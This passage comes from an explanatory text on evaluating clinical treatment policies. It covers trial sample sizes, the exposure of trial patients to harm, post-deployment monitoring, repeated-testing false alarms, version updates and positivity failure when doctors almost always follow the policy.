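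A real trial may need even more patients, because the policy and the doctors will often choose the same treatment. If the policy changes treatment for half of the patients and raises their risk from 1% to 1.5%, the overall rate rises only to 1.25%. Detecting that takes about 28,000 patients per arm. The difference shrinks further if doctors reject the policy's worst recommendations. Rejecting them protects the patients in the trial, but the result then applies only where doctors supervise the policy as closely.

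A trial of this size would also expose many people to the harm it is designed to detect. If the rate really is 1.5%, about 39 more patients would have a severe event in the policy arm than under usual care. An independent committee should therefore review the results as they accumulate and be able to stop the trial early.

### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals are unlikely to run a trial with 15,500 patients for every new policy. Monitoring can continue long after a smaller trial ends and can include kinds of patients that the trial excluded. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 1,000 patients a month under a policy and knows from long experience that the usual rate of a severe event is 1%. They would need about 3,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% by comparing the new rate with this fixed one. That would take three and a half months, during which a policy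 that raised the rate to 1.5% would cause 17 or 18 additional severe events.

This calculation assumes a single test at the end. If the hospitals tested the accumulated results every month at the same 5% threshold, they would have about a 20% chance of a false alarm within a year. They would need a stricter threshold, and therefore more patients.

The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one. If the hospitals start admitting sicker patients, the rate may rise even though the policy is harmless, and if they admit healthier ones, a harmful policy may look safe. Where doctors are unsure whether the policy or usual care is better, continuing to assign some patients to usual care at random would solve this problem.

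Each update to the policy restarts the patient count. If developers release a new version every three months, each version treats only 3,000 patients, too few for the test above. Pooling data across versions helps only if the versions carry similar risks. The hospitals should therefore record which version made each recommendation, whether the doctor followed it, and why.

A policy can also become harder to evaluate from records when doctors usually follow it. In the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations. If that continued in routine use, the records would soon contain hardly any similar patients who received a different dose, and positivity would fail. The hospitals might notice that severe events had become more common but be unable to tell from recent records which other treatment would have prevented them.
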